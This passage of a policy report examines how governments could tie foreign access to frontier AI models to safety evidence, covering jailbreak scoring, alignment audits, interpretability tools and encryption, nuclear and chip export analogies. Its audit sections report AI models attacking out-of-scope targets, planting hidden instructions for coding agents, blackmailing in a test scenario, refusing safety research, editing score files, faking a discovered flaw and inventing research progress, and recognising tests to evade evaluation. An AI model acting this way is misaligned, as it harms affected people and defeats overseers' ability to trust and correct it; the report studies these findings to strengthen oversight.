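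Because the draft adds the scores together, a jailbreak with a small capability gain can score too high by being broad, easy and public, while a very dangerous one may start too low because few people know about it. The power to raise a level helps with the second problem, but apart from the rule for zero gain, the draft has no way to correct a score that is too high.

Other scales would produce different ratings. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* describes a score from 0 to 10, with 40% of the weight based on how many developers and models a technique affects. Anthropic's scale is meant to measure how much danger a weakness adds. Security experts argued in June that the Fable bypass also worked on other models. That would raise its score on 0DIN's scale, but it could lower the capability gain on Anthropic's if those other models gave an attacker the same help.

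The draft does not settle who should score jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the scale but warn that developers who grade jailbreaks of their own models have a reason to understate the severity. Both want independent experts to hear appeals, and eventually an outside body to grade reports for the whole industry. They also want similar scales for other dangers, since CJS covers only hacking.

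As of November 22, 2026, Anthropic still described the scale on its page as an early draft. The company has said it will start work on temporary defences as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe class. But the draft sets no level at which a government should restrict a model, so officials could use the scale to describe the next Fable bypass and still disagree with the developer about whether to switch the model off.

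### What a licensing officer could conclude

Suppose the United States required a licence for remote use of frontier models, and a developer applied to serve a power company in Poland. The developer reports in its application that the model finished The Last Ones in six of ten runs with the classifiers off. With the classifiers on, testers found no universal jailbreak in 3,000 hours, and the only known narrow jailbreak is CJS-1.

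The officer could conclude that the underlying model is dangerous in the wrong hands, at least to poorly defended networks, so the case for a licence would have to depend on the safeguards and the customer. If the model had failed all ten runs, she should ask how large the budget was and whether the score was still rising before treating the model as harmless.

She could also conclude that a curious employee, or a petty criminal with a stolen password, would probably not get much dangerous help. But a foreign intelligence service that had taken over the power company's accounts might, because it could search for longer than the testers did and would have no reason to report what it found.

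The CJS-1 rating means that an assessor judged the known jailbreak to be minor at the time. Anyone relying on the rating should check who made that judgment and what they compared the jailbreak with. The rating does not cover jailbreaks that nobody has reported.

She could address some of this uncertainty in the licence terms. She might approve only the version the testers examined, because Mythos Preview's results improved between versions without a new release. She could also require the developer to monitor the accounts, report serious jailbreaks within a day and submit to new tests after six months. If the power company asked for the weights instead, the 3,000 hours would be of very little use.

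She could not determine from the tests how much risk to accept. Six completed attacks out of ten might be tolerable for a supervised team at a Polish power company but unacceptable for an anonymous reseller. Even with a better test score, she would need a policy from her government to make that decision.

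## What interpretability and alignment audits can establish

The licensing officer in the Polish case can learn from her test results what a user could get out of the model, but little about what the model might do without being asked. To find that out, investigators can watch how a model behaves when it has a chance to misbehave. With enough access, they can also study the computations behind its behaviour.

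### Attacks nobody requested

UK AISI gives each of its hacking tasks a defined scope, so its testers can see when a model goes beyond it. In September 2026 the institute reported on a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, which it had run with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. According to The Next Web, Astra completed a supply-chain attack on targets outside the task's scope in 29.2% of runs, although nobody had requested one. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%. (In a supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with software that other people then install.)

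The attacks took place entirely in simulation. The 29.2% rate at which Astra attacked outsiders doesn't apply to ordinary sessions, because ordinary customers get the classifiers and most never ask for anything like hacking. A model told to break into one system may also be more likely to break into another. But the newer model went out of bounds more than four times as often as the older one, so officials can't assume that stronger models will keep to their instructions better.

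Scientific American reports that the institute found 19 out-of-scope actions in 10 of the 122 runs in its July evaluation, which gave agents real internet access. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Agents sent malicious files to real people, planted hidden instructions meant to manipulate AI coding systems, and left accounts that later agents could reuse. In one case, a human maintainer rejected the code an agent submitted. The institute found no evidence that anyone was harmed.

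Screening customers can't prevent a model from misbehaving, so an official would want to know how likely the model is to do so. UK AISI considers this much harder to determine than what a model can do, because testers must work out whether it will misbehave when it has the opportunity.

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* describes tests of whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI company. The testers found no confirmed sabotage, although Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 frequently refused to help with the research. The absence of confirmed sabotage is reassuring if the models would behave the same way outside a test.

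### When a model recognises the test

In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported an attempt to train OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to avoid covert actions, such as secretly sabotaging a task. After the training, the share of cases in which the models acted covertly fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

These two models often wrote in their reasoning, before answering, that the situation looked like a test. The researchers found that this awareness made covert actions less common. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from better recognition of tests, and an official who saw only the 0.4% figure could not tell how much.

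In this case the written reasoning revealed the problem. But OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor. A model may also recognise that it is being tested without writing anything about it, and then the only trace might be in its internal computations.

### How investigators read a model's internals

A language model converts each word fragment into a long list of numbers and passes the list through a series of layers that each change the numbers. The intermediate numbers are called activations. Unlike the weights, which stay the same after training, the activations depend on the text the model is processing. Investigators begin by running the model on chosen texts and recording its activations, which customers who use the model through an API never see.

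Next, investigators look for patterns that stand for concepts. A concept usually corresponds to a "direction", a particular mixture of many numbers in the list. A single number rarely stands for one concept, because models represent more concepts than they have numbers to hold them.

A simple way to find a direction is to train a probe. An investigator might record the activations for 500 honest answers and 500 lies, then calculate the combination of activations that best separates them. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, told 80,000 Hours that probes are boring but work. However, a probe finds only the concept the investigator had in mind. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) add in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that a probe may pick up information the model contains but doesn't use.

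A sparse autoencoder doesn't require investigators to choose a concept first. It is a second network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few entries in a very large dictionary of directions, called features. Researchers then name each feature by looking at the texts that activate it. Amodei wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. On those figures, the company had found about 3% of the concepts.

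The last step is to change the activations and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives the example of asking Claude how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The word "spider" is not in the question or the answer, but researchers found a pattern for it partway through the model's layers. When they replaced it with the pattern for "ant", Claude answered 6 instead of 8. Without this test, they could not have ruled out that the spider pattern was a by-product with no effect on the answer.

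The researchers found the spider pattern with a new tool, the Jacobian lens. Suppose *h* is the activation at some layer and position in a text, and *f* is the activation in the final layer, at the same position or a later one. A small change in *h* causes a change in *f*, and the Jacobian is the table of numbers that says how large each part of that change is. The researchers averaged these tables over many positions and 1,000 texts:

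*J* = average of ∂*f*/∂*h*

To read an activation, researchers multiply it by *J* and then apply the model's own method of turning its final layer into words. This scores every word fragment in the model's vocabulary. The highest-scoring fragments are those the activation generally makes the model more likely to produce, immediately or later. Averaging over many texts removes effects peculiar to any one text.

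### Four teams and a hidden objective

In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether auditors could discover a hidden aim in a deliberately flawed model. They trained the model to believe that the programs that score a model's answers during training had certain biases, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate. The model learned to satisfy these biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

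Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective. The three teams that had the weights and training data found it, but the fourth team, which could only send the model prompts, did not find it.

This is good evidence that access helps, but it doesn't show which kind of access helped most, because the successful teams had both the weights and the data. Searching the training data for suspicious documents is different from studying activations. Amodei says that some of the successful teams used interpretability tools productively, which implies that others succeeded without them. Four teams and one model are also a small sample.

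The teams had an advantage over real auditors because they were looking for a flaw that someone had planted. An auditor of a commercial model doesn't know whether there is a flaw to find, and so doesn't know when to stop looking.

In 2026 Gurnee and colleagues applied the Jacobian lens to the same flawed model. Just before the model answered, "reward" and "bias" were among the 25 highest-scoring words, even when the question was "What is 17 times 23?" Neither word was on the list for a version of the model without the hidden objective. But the researchers already knew which words to look for. Most of the others were unremarkable, such as "chat" and "assistant", and an auditor without that knowledge might have overlooked "reward" and "bias".

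The researchers also studied a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks and, as a result, had begun to misbehave in other ways. On ordinary coding requests, words such as "fake" and "secretly" scored highly as the model began its answer. Later safety training weakened this signal but did not remove it. The researchers found no signal on prompts unrelated to coding. An auditor who tested the model only on everyday conversation would therefore have missed the problem, even with full access to the model's internals.

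### Making a model overlook the test

The researchers also used the lens to study whether the model recognizes tests. In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 works as an email assistant and learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair, which it could use for blackmail. The words "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the readings before the model had written anything.

The researchers ran six versions of the scenario 30 times each, and the model never attempted blackmail. They then removed the directions for "fake", "fictional" and similar words from its activations and repeated the 180 runs. The model stated that the scenario was a test in 3% of these runs, down from 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 of them, or about 7%.

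An examiner who saw only the first set of runs could have applied the rule for zero failures and concluded, with 95% confidence, that the rate was below about 1.7%. That estimate would have been fair only when the model could recognise the test.

The 7% figure is also not an estimate of how often Sonnet 4.5 would blackmail someone in real use. The scenario is contrived, and removing a few dozen directions may have disturbed other parts of the model's reasoning. In most of the altered runs it still refused, on the grounds that blackmail is wrong. But the experiment shows that the original result depended partly on the model recognising the test, which counting refusals could not have established.

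Anthropic has used such methods on models before releasing them. Its system card for Sonnet 4.5, the testing report published with the model, had already described experiments in which researchers suppressed signs that the model recognized it was being tested. The company also applied the lens during its audit of Claude Opus 4.6. When investigators asked that model to improve a system's performance score, it instead edited the file containing the score. The word "manipulation" scored highly in the lens readings as the model typed the false values. In another case, the model failed to find a software flaw and decided to insert one and present it as a discovery. "Panic" appeared in the readings when it switched to this plan.

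A careful reviewer could have caught both deceptions by reading what the model did. The lens adds some evidence that they were not innocent mistakes, and it takes few enough resources to be used for flagging suspicious records for people to read. It is more valuable when the record is ambiguous, as in a case from the system card for Opus 4.5. The model received fabricated search results claiming that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team, ignored them, and reported invented research progress. A reviewer with only the text could not have ruled out that the model simply failed to read the results. The lens readings included "fake" and "injection", which suggests that the model had identified the results as an attempt to manipulate it and had not told the user.

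### Amodei's scan and Nanda's doubts

In 2025, Amodei argued that seeing inside models was essential because asking a deceptive model about its aims was like asking a suspected terrorist whether he was one. He hoped for a check comparable to a medical scan, which would probably reveal a wide range of problems, including deception and weaknesses to jailbreaks. Anthropic's goal was that by 2027 interpretability could "reliably detect most model problems". He expected the full version to take five to ten years, and thought it too early for a law requiring such scans. (He also supported chip controls, partly as a way to gain time for this work.)

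In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Nanda (2025) agreed that behaviour is an unreliable guide but argued that interpretability has equally serious problems. The tools introduce errors, and concepts overlap inside the model, so an investigator can easily miss one. Proving that a model contains no mechanism for deception is especially hard, because the investigator may have overlooked one, and nobody knows whether understanding 99% of a model would be enough. Nanda still wanted more interpretability research, but as one imperfect method among several.

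He thought reading a model's written reasoning was probably a better first choice for the powerful systems of the near future. He also suggested editing that reasoning so that the model believes it has already ruled out being tested. OpenAI's report on Astra makes both ideas look less promising than they did in 2025.

Another objection, raised by a reader of Nanda's post, is that a model's internals may be more honest than what it writes, because developers work hard to make its answers sound friendly. This is plausible, but training can change the internals as well. Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles whenever someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Words such as "honest" and "integrity" then appeared in readings of its internals during ordinary tasks. The model also behaved more honestly in this experiment, but a developer might produce the reassuring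 words without the honest behaviour. An auditor should therefore ask whether the developer's training could have affected the readings.

By late 2025 Nanda had given up on the most ambitious version of interpretability. According to Wiblin's summary of their interview, Nanda thought it was "probably dead" because he saw no way to understand deeply and reliably what a model is thinking. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) explained that his team would stop trying to understand models completely and choose work that it could check against practical tasks. He cited Anthropic's experiments on Claude Sonnet's ability to recognise tests, in which adding or removing a direction worked better than more complex methods.

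The Jacobian lens gives Amodei some support. Researchers used this method, which needs little computing, to detect that a model had recognised a test without saying so. Nanda replicated the main findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. In his part of the *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, he called the evidence compelling and said he would like to use the lens to audit Google's Gemini models. Anthropic invited the commentary, but Nanda works for a competitor and ran his own experiments.

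He also predicted that the lens would miss important things and raise many false alarms. He expects it to be most useful for suggesting explanations that auditors can test. Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that monitoring with the lens is sufficient. The lens can name only concepts that correspond to a single word fragment, so it might not clearly show a plan that has no such name. Some readings make no sense to the researchers. The patterns it reads account for less than a tenth of the variation in the model's activations, and well-practised behaviour can bypass them. When researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in these patterns, Claude named the wrong language for a passage but continued the passage in fluent Spanish. The lens might also miss misconduct that had become equally automatic.

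So far, the evidence fits Nanda's view better. Anthropic has found real problems by looking inside its models, but nobody has shown that these methods find most problems, which was the company's goal for 2027. For an export decision, a bad result from an internal audit is more informative than a clean one, because a model that passes may still have a fault that the auditors' tools can't detect. If auditors find signs of deception and confirm them by changing the model's activations, a government has good reason to delay access.

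### Levels of assurance

An official who receives an audit report also needs to know how hard the auditors looked and how much they took on trust. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe this.

| Level | What auditors can examine | Time and rough cost | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Answers from several versions of a model, with classifiers on or off, and a few internal documents | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Abilities that are hard to elicit, and any deliberate concealment |
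| AAL-2 | Some model internals, samples of training and testing logs, decision records and staff | Months; $1 million or more | Problems outside the samples, secret training runs and sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3 | All models' weights and internals, with continuous monitoring | Several years; several million dollars a year | Deception that involves tampering with the monitoring, or collusion |
| AAL-4 | Everything in AAL-3, plus the hardware, with unannounced inspections | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Entirely new methods of evasion |

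The costs are loose estimates. In January 2026, when the proposal came out, AAL-1 was the highest level auditors had achieved. Brundage and colleagues recommended it as a minimum for frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. They thought AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, if companies and governments invested soon.

The team that failed in the 2025 exercise had roughly the model access that AAL-1 allows. A clean AAL-1 report would therefore be weak evidence that a model has no hidden objective, though it could be useful evidence about hacking ability. AAL-4 is meant for cases where the auditor has to assume that the developer is cheating. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the United States and China might need it to check each other's compliance with an AI safety agreement.

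Brundage and colleagues propose auditing whole companies as well as models, because an accurate audit of one product can still give a wrong picture of the danger. A developer may have a well-guarded public model, a less restricted version for selected partners and a copy of the weights in a customer's data centre. An audit of the public model provides little evidence about the other two, which may matter more to an export official. Results also go out of date when the developer changes a filter or gives the model a new tool. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each report to list its assumptions and to expire automatically when one of them stops being true.

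### What a foreign auditor may see

The higher levels of assurance require access that export controls are most likely to restrict. To use the Jacobian lens, an auditor must run calculations through the model's layers, which an ordinary customer API doesn't allow. Brundage and colleagues note that export controls may limit what foreign nationals can see. A government could therefore make foreign access depend on a deep audit while its own rules prevented foreigners from conducting one.

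As of December 2026, the United States has no published rule on model weights, so a developer could probably let a British auditor examine a model's internals. Another letter like the one in June could change that.

Brundage and colleagues suggest lending auditors monitored computers or having them work at the developer's offices, as buyers sometimes do when they examine another firm's secrets before a merger. Working on site reduces the risk of theft because the weights never leave the building, but the deemed-export rule could still cover a French auditor in San Francisco.

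The developer could divide the team so that American auditors work with the model's internals while their French colleagues design the tests and study the results. The French members would then have to trust the Americans to notice anything unusual, which is a weakness because much of the work consists of following up unexpected results.

A sealed computing environment would let the French auditor run her own tests without seeing the weights. The developer loads the model onto protected hardware, the auditor sends in her test program, and the hardware releases only the results that both sides have agreed to share. The developer can't see the tests either, so it can't train the model to pass them. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and UK AISI have tried such a system on Nvidia H100 chips, but only with small models that were not in commercial use.

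The legal case for this arrangement looks fairly good, because a list of 25 words reveals almost nothing about a model's weights. The lens also suits a sealed environment because it needs little computing. Nanda found that it works well even when he averages over only ten short texts. But an auditor who sees "fraud" in a reading will want to examine other layers and remove the pattern to see whether the model's behavior changes. Requiring the developer to approve each new kind of output could make the audit very slow, while approving everything might let her extract enough activations to help someone copy the model.

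Government evaluators can work under security clearance and agreements between states, which a private auditor in Paris usually can't. UK AISI's test of Opus 4.5 before release shows that a developer will sometimes give a foreign government early access, although the published summary doesn't mention access to the model's internals. A country with no such institute, such as Kenya, would have to trust UK AISI or CAISI. The embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI might be more independent of the Commerce Department than CAISI is, but a foreign government would still depend on what the companies let them report.

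The least intrusive option is to share the audit report. Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, regulators, and a summary or redacted version to the public. An allied regulator could receive more than the public does, including which model versions the auditors examined, what level of assurance they reached and what the developer refused to show them. If the developer refused without good reason, Brundage and colleagues say the auditors should draw an adverse conclusion, as financial auditors do.

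A report doesn't require sending the weights anywhere, but its readers can't run a new test when they doubt a result. A report at AAL-2 might be enough for a hospital that wants to use a model to summarise patient notes. A defence ministry considering the same model for its networks would have good reason to insist that its own staff test it, ideally in a sealed environment.

Foreign auditors can meanwhile practice on open-weight models, as Nanda did with Qwen. They would learn how to look for deception and how often their tools raise false alarms, but not whether Fable or Astra has a hidden objective, because those models come from other companies and were trained on different data.

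## How encryption, nuclear and chip exports use technical evidence

Exporters of other sensitive goods already have to supply technical evidence before shipping. An American company selling certain encryption products abroad must first describe them to the government. A country that wants to import a reactor normally has to accept international inspections. Since January 2026, Nvidia has needed an independent laboratory to test certain chips before sending them to China. AI models change faster than any of these goods, and their behavior depends more on what users type, which limits how far officials could copy these methods.

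### Encryption: a questionnaire and a 30-day wait

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. In the early 1990s the United States classed strong encryption as a munition because a foreign army or a criminal could use it to hide messages from American intelligence. Companies often sold foreigners a weaker version with a 40-bit key. An *n*-bit key has 2^*n* possible values, so an attacker can find a 40-bit key in at most about a trillion guesses. Trying every 64-bit key takes about 17 million times as many.

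The government moved control of commercial encryption exports to the Commerce Department in 1996 and then loosened the rules in stages. In October 2000, the Bureau of Export Administration (2000), as BIS was then called, let companies send trial versions to foreign testers if they described the product by the time of export. A 2002 BIS rule let companies export mass-market products with keys longer than 64 bits to most countries without a licence, after a 30-day review. BIS's *Encryption Export Controls* (2010) replaced the wait for most of these products with a registration and yearly reports.

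The United States relaxed its controls on encryption exports, probably mainly because foreign companies sold comparable products and online trade needed secure connections. Nobody had shown that strong encryption was harmless to American intelligence.

Most encryption products now leave the United States under License Exception ENC, which lets companies export without an individual licence if they meet its terms. Exporters can classify ordinary products themselves and ship at once, but they must send BIS a classification request for more sensitive ones. BIS's *§ 740.17 Encryption commodities, software, and technology (ENC)* lists these sensitive products, which include high-capacity network equipment, unpublished source code and tools for breaking into networks.

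The exporter fills in a questionnaire, BIS's *Supplement No. 6 to Part 742*, about the product's algorithms, key lengths and communication protocols, and how its design keeps users from altering the encryption. The exporter must also supply the source code of any unpublished algorithm the product uses. None of the questions cover whether the product is safe or how well it withstands attack. A coordinator at Fort Meade, where the NSA has its headquarters, reviews every request. The government therefore learns from the review what encryption it will encounter abroad, but gets little evidence about the product's safety.

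If BIS has not objected after 30 days, the exporter may go ahead. BIS can pause this period while it seeks more information. A company that leaves a question unanswered for 14 days can lose the exception for that product, and a company whose product doesn't qualify needs an ordinary licence. Exporters can usually ship to customers in listed favoured countries as soon as they file the request.

The provision on network penetration tools comes closest to covering a model like Mythos 5. A licence exception lets a company sell such a tool to private customers in most countries 30 days after filing, but the company generally needs a licence to sell to governments outside a list of favoured countries. It can't use the exception if it knows the buyer will attack a system without the owner's permission. BIS considers what the tool does and who buys it, but does not require the tool to block misuse.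 The provision covers only products that contain controlled encryption, so it would not automatically apply to a model.

### Nuclear supply: inspection after delivery

In nuclear trade, "safeguards" means international accounting and inspection, not filters on a product. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) bars its parties from supplying nuclear material, or equipment designed for it, to a "non-nuclear-weapon State" unless the material is under these safeguards. The treaty recognises only five nuclear-weapon states, so any other country counts as a non-nuclear-weapon state even if it has since built a bomb.

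Countries declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors compare the records with what they find. If a store held 100 kilograms of uranium, received 20 and shipped 30, it should now hold 90. If inspectors find 85, the country has to explain the missing five. Inspectors also use seals and cameras to detect whether anyone has moved material between visits.

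The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), now 48 governments, adds its own conditions. It began meeting in 1975, a year after India exploded a nuclear device, which showed that a buyer could misuse technology supplied for peaceful purposes. Since 1992 its members have required safeguards on all of the recipient's nuclear activities as a condition of significant new exports, according to the group's history in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026). Without this requirement, a country could comply with safeguards on an imported reactor while building a bomb at a site without them. The guidelines are not legally binding, and each government applies them through its own export licences.

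Under the group's guidelines, in the IAEA's *Communication received from the Permanent Mission of the Republic of Korea* (2016), the recipient's agreement with the IAEA must be in force before the first delivery, and the checks continue afterwards. The guidelines have no equivalent to the 30-day wait. If the IAEA can no longer apply safeguards, the supplier and recipient should arrange other checks, and a recipient that rejects them should let the supplier take the goods back. Suppliers that suspect a violation should consult each other and consider suspending deliveries.

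Even when a country accepts inspections, a principle adopted in 1994 requires suppliers to be satisfied that a transfer would not contribute to the spread of nuclear weapons. Suppliers had learned in the early 1990s that Iraq, a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, had bought uncontrolled industrial goods and used them to make controlled nuclear equipment. Inspectors can easily miss such hidden work if they check only what a country declares, so from 1997 the IAEA strengthened its system to look for undeclared activities.

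### The exception for India

India has nuclear weapons and has never joined the NPT, so it could not meet the condition on full safeguards without giving up its weapons. On September 6, 2008, the suppliers exempted it from that condition. They adopted the exemption by consensus from an American draft, according to the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *NSG Public Statement* (2008).

The Nuclear Suppliers Group (2008) still required some verification. Members may supply only civil facilities that the IAEA inspects. India had promised to separate these from its military facilities, continue its moratorium on nuclear tests, control its own exports and refrain from spreading enrichment technology. However, inspectors at a civil reactor can't see what happens at a military one. Imported uranium might also free India's own uranium for weapons, even if every inspection was accurate.

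*Statement by Prime Minister Dr. Manmohan Singh on the Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2008) called the decision a recognition of India's "impeccable non-proliferation credentials." The Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF) said that the exemption violated the NPT and that the United States had put strong pressure on six governments that objected.

WILPF's legal claim is hard to sustain on the treaty's words alone, because suppliers must still have safeguards on the material they send. The claim is stronger under a decision of the treaty's 1995 conference that full safeguards should be a condition of new supply. Singh's argument did concern evidence, since a country's record of not passing on technology is relevant to whether it will pass it on later. But no inspection had shown that India met the old condition, and the suppliers changed it because they wanted civil nuclear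 trade with India.

### Chips: a laboratory test before each shipment

Until January 15, 2026, BIS normally refused applications to sell chips like Nvidia's H200 to China. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review for these applications. A chip qualifies only if its processing speed, measured in TPP, is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth, the rate at which it exchanges data with its memory, is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 is under both limits, with a TPP of about 15,832 and a bandwidth of about 4,800 gigabytes a second.

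The exporter states the chip's specifications in its application and names a laboratory to test the chip. Before each shipment leaves the United States, the laboratory measures processing performance, memory and connection speeds, and confirms that they do not exceed the stated figures. The laboratory may test a representative sample of its own choosing. The exporter then sends the laboratory's certificate to BIS.

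The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and do the testing there. It may not own a stake in any party to the sale or gain from the export beyond its fee. BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time and for any reason, and the exporter then loses case-by-case review until it finds another. An exporter that neither supplies the required certification nor commits to doing so before export faces a presumption of denial.

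Testing the chips in the United States may also have a financial purpose. President Trump had said he would allow the sales in return for a 25% fee, which is easier to collect on chips made in Taiwan if they pass through American customs.

The test shows that a chip is no more powerful than the exporter claims, but not who will use it. BIS relies on other conditions for that, including the customer checks and the cap on total shipments. Under one condition, a customer that rents out the chips needs BIS's agreement before passing model weights trained on them to anyone not disclosed in the licence application. Read literally, this could stop a Chinese cloud company from publishing such a model.

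Saif Khan, a former White House official, predicted in Reuters' *US approves Nvidia H200 exports to China with some conditions* that the customer checks would be hard to enforce. Reuters later reported that a US-blacklisted Chinese university with deep ties to the army had bought H200s in October, according to Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026). Those chips could all have passed the laboratory test even though the buyer was blacklisted.

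BIS set no deadline for its decisions, and Nvidia said that review and licensing took more than half a year. AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told Congress in July that exports had been "minimal". China also had to approve the shipments, and it let the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent through in August under case-by-case import licences, according to James (2026) in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.

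By May 11, BIS had approved the sale of 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips to companies with Chinese ties, about a quarter of the number requested. These figures come from a congressional report described in the Associated Press's *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). The approved buyers included Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu, which the Pentagon says have ties to the Chinese military. By late November, Nvidia had stopped shipping H200s to China despite the approvals.

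The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three unnamed people who said that Kessler had pressed his staff to speed up approvals. *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he sometimes did so over other agencies' objections. A BIS spokesperson pointed to the additional national security requirements in the January rule, and the Commerce Department says that the final licence conditions protected national security. Even if the reports of pressure are right, all the chips may have been within the technical limits. The technical condition restricted which chips could go to China, but left officials wide discretion over how many could be sold and to whom.

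### How a model differs

| Item | What the evidence describes | When someone collects it | What puts it out of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption product | The algorithms and keys in the design | Before the first export | A change to the algorithms or another controlled feature |
| Nuclear material and equipment | What the recipient country holds and does with it | Before supply and throughout the agreement | Undeclared activity, or inspectors losing access |
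| AI chip | The speed and memory of a sample | Before each shipment | Very little, unless someone modifies the chip |
| Frontier model on the developer's servers | How one version answered the testers' requests | Mostly before release | A new version, a changed filter, a new tool or a new jailbreak |

Chips of one design are nearly identical, so a laboratory can test a few and learn about the whole batch. A buyer also cannot make a chip exceed its design limits by rewording a request. An AI model, however, may refuse one user and write an exploit for another who words the request differently, even though its weights are the same. Testing a sample of requests is therefore a poor guide to what a determined attacker will get.

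A new jailbreak can also make a test result misleading even if the developer has changed nothing. Encryption has a similar problem, since a mathematician may find a flaw in a trusted algorithm, but BIS's questionnaire was never meant to rule out such flaws.

Some properties of a model are as stable as a chip's speed, such as the parameter count and number of training operations in China's draft. An examiner with access to the developer's records could check them once for each version. But these properties don't measure how well the safeguards work.

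### What officials could borrow

BIS could adapt the laboratory conditions fairly easily. It could require that a model tester have no financial stake beyond its fee, choose its own sample and lose its status if it did poor work. Since a remotely served model never arrives at a border, the tester could open ordinary accounts at times it chose and test the live service. Its certificate would have to name the version tested, including the classifiers. BIS should not copy the requirement that the tester be American, because this would exclude UK AISI.

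A deadline like the one for encryption would also help developers. An exporter using License Exception ENC can go ahead if officials don't respond in time, whereas the review under Executive Order 14409 ends without any permission. Releasing a model with dangerous abilities because officials didn't respond would be risky, though, so BIS might limit this rule to modest updates or customers in allied countries.

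BIS would need a different rule for changes to models than the one it uses for encryption products. A company doesn't have to resubmit an encryption product after a patch or an ordinary upgrade, but a small patch to a model's classifier might open a serious gap. A 30-day review of every patch would be worse. Under that rule, Anthropic could not have installed its improved classifier during the 18 days of the June order.

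The encryption rules offer a possible compromise, because a company that only lengthens a product's keys does not need a new review. It reports the change before export and certifies that nothing else is different. A model developer could likewise install stronger safeguards after giving notice, but would have to wait for a review before loosening them or adding a dangerous ability. This would be harder to apply to models, since safeguards are harder to compare than key lengths and a retrained classifier may block one attack better and another worse.

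Officials could make permission depend on continuing checks, as in nuclear supply, and keep the right to suspend delivery while they investigate. Suspension is easier with remote access than with reactors because the developer can close an account at once. The nuclear suppliers' guidelines also recommend providing enrichment equipment on terms that don't let the recipient copy it. Keeping a model's weights on the developer's servers similarly helps prevent copying, although a customer can still try distillation.

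The right to take goods back would be of little use once weights had gone abroad, because a recipient could return the file and keep a copy. Material accounting fails for the same reason: it detects stolen uranium because the store comes up short, but copying a weights file leaves the original in place and the count correct. Inspectors would have to watch the computers and their connections, as the security conditions in the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have required.

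Officials also have no body like the IAEA to send, because neither UK AISI nor CAISI has a treaty right to enter a foreign data centre. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines are effective partly because the United States, Russia and China all belong to the group, so a country that refuses inspections has few other places to buy a reactor. AI has no such group, and a foreign company that refuses American conditions on a model can download a Chinese one.

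## Should foreign access depend on verified safety?

A government could refuse foreigners a frontier model until someone has verified its safety, and let them use it afterwards. The United States did something like this with Fable 5 in June 2026, but without a rule stating what Anthropic's repair had to achieve. The argument for making it a rule has five premises:

1. Some risks of foreign access depend on properties of the model, such as what it can do and how well its safeguards work.
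2. Testers can check those properties well enough to support a decision.
3. Officials can use the results promptly and treat all developers alike.
4. The condition rewards developers for building better safeguards.
5. Refusing access to a model that fails still reduces risk, even when foreigners can turn to rival models.

If all five claims are true, safety evidence should determine foreign access in at least some cases. Each claim has serious defenders, though few of them defend all five.

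### Dangerous models and rival states

Amodei published *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026, days before the order against his company. The essay names four risks that he thinks justify mandatory testing: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that speeds up the other three. All four depend on what a model can do or how it behaves.

Even opponents of the order accept that AI models could help attackers. The security experts who asked Lutnick to lift the order wrote in their *Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections* that AI makes it far easier to find and exploit software flaws. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) reject export controls on models in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, but agree that a model like Mythos could give a hostile actor real advantages if its guardrails failed.

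The main objection is that states restrict access in order to stay ahead, so a developer could prove its model is safe and still be denied permission. Graylin and Rosenwasser think American policy assumes the country will gain most from AI by keeping its best models from rivals. In 2025 Amodei wrote that democracies must remain ahead of autocracies in AI.

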